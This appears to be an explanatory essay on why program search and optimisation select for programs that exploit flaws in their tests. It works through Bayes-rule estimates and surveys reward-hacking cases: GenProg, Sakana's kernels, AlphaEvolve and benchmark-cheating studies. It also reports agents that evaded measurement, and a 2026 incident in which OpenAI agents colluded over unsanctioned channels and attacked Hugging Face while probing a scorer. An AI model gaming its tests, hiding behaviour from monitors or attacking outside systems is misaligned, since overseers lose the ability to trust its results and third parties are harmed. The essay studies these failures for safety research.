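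The estimate for worms changes when flaws become easier to find. At an assumed 150 bits, a worm like Slammer was beyond any blind search. For a language model, the copying code is close to what people have already written, so the difficulty of producing the whole worm depends largely on how hard it is to find a usable flaw. Defenders can use the same systems to search their own software first and repair the flaws they find. The contest's systems also produced repairs, but a repair protects only the computers whose owners install it.

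## What the search rewards and whether that makes danger more likely

A search keeps only the programs that pass its test, and dangerous programs can be far rarer or far more common among these than among all the programs the search proposes. The DARPA contest, for example, rewarded systems for finding flaws in software, so an attacker could have used any system that did well in it. The harms considered here are damage to files and computers, and wrong results that people rely on.

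### The share of danger among survivors

Let d be the share of proposals that are dangerous. Let a be the probability that a dangerous program passes the test, and b the probability that a harmless one does. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the share of dangerous programs among the survivors is

d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × b).

Suppose a test has 30 yes-or-no questions and compares a program's answers with a file of correct ones. By mistake, the test was written so that it finds no errors if the file is missing. One in a billion of the programs the search proposes deletes every file it can reach, including the answer file, and therefore passes. The search restores the answer file before the next trial. The harmless programs only guess, and each has about a 1 in 1.07 billion chance of getting all 30 answers right. Ten billion proposals then include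 about ten programs that delete files and about nine that guess every answer correctly. About 52% of the programs that pass are dangerous, so a search that keeps the first one to pass has about an even chance of keeping one that will delete its user's files.

With only ten questions, guessers would pass once in 1,024 tries, and deleters would make up about one in a million of the programs that pass. With 40 questions, deleters would make up 99.9% of them. A harder test makes this problem worse because it screens out guessers but not deleters.

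A search can also make a dangerous result less likely. Suppose a language model writes scripts to clear out temporary data, and one script in a hundred deletes the wrong folder. The search runs each script on an isolated copy of the machine and compares the files before and after, which catches all but one in a thousand of the bad scripts. One harmless script in ten does the job well enough to pass. Among the scripts that pass, about 1 in 9,900 is bad, down from 1 in 100 before the search.

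When d and the resulting share are both small, the test multiplies the share by roughly a/b. If dangerous and harmless programs pass equally often, the share stays the same.

A test can only choose among the programs that the search proposes, so the chance of keeping a dangerous program is never higher than the chance of proposing one, however bad the test is. A blind search with the budget of 2^79 tests won't produce a 150-bit worm, even if the test gives worms the highest score. This limit is much less reassuring for a search that builds on partial successes, because d can rise as the search goes on.

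### Small errors in a test

*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) begins with a case where an argument from rarity works. The number 82,000 contains only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has found a number above 1 for which this is true in every base from 2 to 6. Each extra digit in base 6 doubles the number of candidates, but a candidate must also contain only 0s and 1s in base 5, where a typical digit has a 2 in 5 chance of being 0 or 1. The odds against a candidate therefore grow faster than the number of candidates, and a check of all numbers of up to 2,000 digits found none that worked. Garrabrant thinks it reasonable to bet that none exists.

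Garrabrant argues that this kind of reasoning fails when something selects for extreme cases. A number drawn from the standard bell curve has about a 0.003% chance of being above 4, but the largest of a million such numbers is almost certain to be. (The post gives the first figure as 0.006%, which is the chance of being more than 4 from zero in either direction.)

A second example shows that a small error in a test may do no visible harm in a short search but completely change the result of a long one. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, the winner is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. Changing the target to 0.501 hardly affects this. With a million numbers, the winner is almost certainly very close to 1 for the first target and very close to 0 for the second. The two ends of the range differ in distance from the target by only 0.002.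 Ten numbers usually leave gaps much larger than that, so chance decides the winner, but a million numbers leave gaps so small that the 0.002 difference almost always decides it.

One reader of the post objected that the number puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because intelligence can't change whether the number exists. The objection holds for behaviours with a density of zero, such as self-copying in the cellular automaton that Cotler and colleagues designed, but not for behaviours that are merely rare.

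Garrabrant concludes that experiments are not enough and that developers need a deep formal understanding of powerful AI systems, though not certainty that they are safe. One reply is that people also search for ways to exploit each other, yet they keep one another in check fairly well without a deep theory of how people work. Perhaps similar checks could keep working as AI systems gradually become more capable. The usual answer is that software already needs great care to withstand human attackers, and the main difference with AI is how much harm a failure would do. The argument from mutual checks seems reasonable for searches whose mistakes people can notice and undo, but it gives little reassurance about a program that does its damage during the first run.

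### Options that only look good

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) applies the worry to a search through possible futures. Armstrong imagines a malicious AI that can act only by designing future worlds for people to inspect and choose from. It would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering where they won't look. A world is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide things.

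Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world will reach them even though nobody designed them.

Armstrong also gives a reason to expect few siren worlds. A siren world has to include both the suffering and everything that conceals it, while a good world has nothing to conceal. If the concealment takes an extra 20 bits to describe, a simplicity prior gives a siren world about a millionth of the weight of a good world that is otherwise as simple. Someone who picked at random among the worlds that passed inspection would then probably get a good one.

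Picking the world with the highest score is more dangerous because it favours what Armstrong calls marketing worlds. These may hide nothing, but everything in them serves to impress the inspector. People in a good world don't spend all day announcing how happy they are, so a world of puppets that do could easily score higher.

A search that keeps the highest-scoring program can be far more likely to select one that exploits a flaw in the test than a search that stops at the first acceptable program. Suppose one program in a million does a task acceptably, and one in a trillion exploits a flaw to get an impossibly high score. A search that stops at the first program with an acceptable score has about a one in a million chance of keeping an exploit. A search that tests ten trillion programs and keeps the highest-scoring one will find about ten exploits and almost certainly keep one of them.

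Armstrong therefore recommends weaker searches, which could choose at random among acceptable worlds or consider only a limited set of realistic ones, such as the 33 million combinations of 25 yes-or-no decisions. But accepting the first program that passes is safe only if programs that pass honestly are more common than programs that pass by a trick. The search with the answer file accepted the first program that passed, and it had a 52% chance of keeping a deleter.

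One reader of the post objected that nobody can search through whole universes. That is true, but program search does run large numbers of real candidates. The same reader suggested that marketing worlds are a case of overfitting. The reply was that overfitting means matching random noise in the data, whereas these worlds match the wrong target. The distinction matters because more test cases usually reduce overfitting, but they don't help if every case has the same loophole.

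### Loopholes that searches have found

Researchers in evolutionary computation told each other stories about loopholes for years before *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 anecdotes about surprising results. Several involve GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scores each version by the number of test cases it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the test limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

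A third experiment rewarded programs for matching the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Programs suddenly began to get perfect scores, but when the researchers read them, they found that the programs were still broken. One program had accidentally deleted the text files, and that was enough to make the test useless, because it gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. The deletion helped every other program just as much, so the program that caused it gained no lasting advantage.

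Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop his from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population later rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that used their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, so many still passed the test. He solved the problem by comparing each organism with its ancestors while it ran in the main population. These tiny programs had no understanding of the test, so a program doesn't need to be intelligent to behave differently when someone is measuring it.

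In another case, an evolved program won many games by crashing its opponents. Students at the University of Texas had entered programs in a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The evolved program made a move extremely far away, and its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The score counted only wins, so selection favoured programs that caused these crashes.

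Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't tell us how often such things happen.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The search rewarded kernels that gave correct results quickly, and the company said some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that, in a number of cases, the system had avoided the correctness check by exploiting the evaluation code's use of memory. In an apology reposted on the page *AI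 CUDA Engineer*, the company acknowledged the problem and mentioned other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It then made its test more robust and began revising its results.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon" in experiments with AlphaEvolve. One problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain when a given share of all possible links is present. The answer is a curve showing the minimum for each share. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the test plotted each as a point and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. A smaller area below the lines earned a better score. But parts of the true curve arch above the straight line between their ends, and AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these arches as possible to shrink the measured area.

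The team noticed the loophole because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They replaced the straight lines with a boundary that never falls below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer. Without a known minimum, the same score could have looked like a discovery until someone checked it. Other loopholes came from tests that checked a condition at only a limited number of points, or that relied on a cheap language model's assessment.

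Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, and most of the programs were useless. The cases are evidence that searches find ways around their tests, and a smaller number show that doing so can involve damage.

### How common cheating is among survivors

Two studies have measured something close to the share in Bayes' rule, with cheating in place of danger. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading language models 1,968 computer tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to pass each test without doing the task, and did not show them the test's code. Another language model judged 75% of the 4,848 passing runs to be cheats. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no runs wrongly judged to be cheats.

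At least one cheat worked on 323 of the tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. A model passed by replacing the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

The instruction to cheat must have raised the 75% figure. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem in existing benchmarks with a 2025 finding by Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's o3 exploited loopholes in 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks.

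*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined searches in which agents repeatedly improve a piece of code. The agents could see their scores on one set of tasks but not on a second, hidden set. On KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-chip programs, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without improving results on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design, 46.8% did. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, as we would expect if Garrabrant is right about stronger searches. This measure also counts ordinary overfitting, so not all of these cases involve a loophole.

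Repairing the test can greatly reduce the share. Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which one model attacks a test and a second changes the test to block the attack. The change is kept only if an honest attempt passes the changed test. For KernelBench, they tested the repairs on one task, because all the tasks they used share the same checking code. Before the repairs, 62% of attempts to repeat publicly known cheats succeeded, and afterwards none did. Terminal Bench, a collection of more varied tasks, improved less. The success rate of known cheats fell from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, a reduction of only about 1.2 bits.

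A repair that also blocks legitimate solutions lowers b as well as a, which cancels part of the benefit. On KernelBench, some repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading code, but the honest attempt was always the same reference solution, which didn't load code that way.

Many tasks had several unrelated loopholes, so closing one left the others open. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares this to a prison where the guards start watching one office block and the prisoners dig their tunnel in the next. A commenter on that post replied that simple repairs may be enough, and that developers might avoid building a powerful adversary if each generation of safe systems helps them design the next. On this view, developers mostly need very low failure rates. The KernelBench results fit it better than the Terminal Bench results do.

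### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish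 to steal the answers.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. The flaw these agents had to use could not get them into the software. For an impossible task, b is zero, so any program that passes must have cheated.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

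The incident resembles program search because the agents wrote code, tried it and built on whatever worked to reach a target score. It also shows that an attack on outsiders can be a by-product of trying to pass a test. But unlike a program search, the evaluation was not selecting programs to keep. The agents were finished models that reasoned about the scorer, gave each other assignments and recruited newcomers. A blind search would have had almost no chance of breaking into another company's computers this way.

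OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. The agents were not independent, because each new message could draw in more of them. The formula for a search with independent proposals, which would give a rarity of about five bits, therefore doesn't apply.

The investigation was limited because its three researchers spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their warning that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way at the time. Redwood Research adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The three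 researchers examined neither. The training episodes may be more relevant to program search than the attack itself, because training selects for behaviour that scores well. If cheating raised the agents' scores, gradient descent would have made it more likely.

### Which dangers a useful task favours

Tests for useful work favour some dangers far more than others. The clearest example is exploiting the scorer, which becomes common when a cheat is easier to propose than an honest solution. If cheats are as likely to pass as honest programs but take ten fewer bits to find, about a thousand cheats will pass for every honest program. Most cheats only produce wrong results, but a cheat causes more serious harm when the action that raises its score also does damage elsewhere, as with the deleted files and the crashed opponents.

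A search can reward abilities that have both good and bad uses. For example, a search for programs that find software flaws keeps those that find the most, whether their users intend to repair the flaws or exploit them. The danger here comes from doing the task well, so closing loopholes in the test doesn't help. Limiting who gets the program and what it can access can reduce the danger.

Some dangerous programs would pass because they are competent. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that a system seeking influence would also score well in training, since a good score is a way to gain influence. Suppose one program in 10^100 is competent and honest, one in 10^102 is competent and seeks influence, and practically nothing else passes the test. About 1% of the programs that pass would then be influence-seekers. That share would be the same if both kinds were a billion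 times rarer, provided the search still found a competent program, so the size of the space doesn't matter here. The result depends on how often the search proposes one kind compared with the other. Arguments about scheming are attempts to estimate that ratio. Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seekers would turn up.

If a harmful behavior doesn't raise a program's score, the test doesn't make it more common. In a search for programs that sort numbers, for example, a sorting program with a worm attached scores no better than one without. If the worm takes 150 bits, about one sorting program in 2^150 contains it, both before and after the test. If the test also rewards speed or brevity, the extra code lowers the score and the worm becomes even rarer.

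In an evolutionary search, harmless-looking extra code can spread by luck. If the first program to make a big improvement happens to contain a harmful line that the test never runs, its descendants will probably inherit that line. The average risk over many searches stays about the same, but within a single search the line may end up in nearly all the survivors or in none. Someone who inspects a few survivors from one search could therefore badly misjudge the next.
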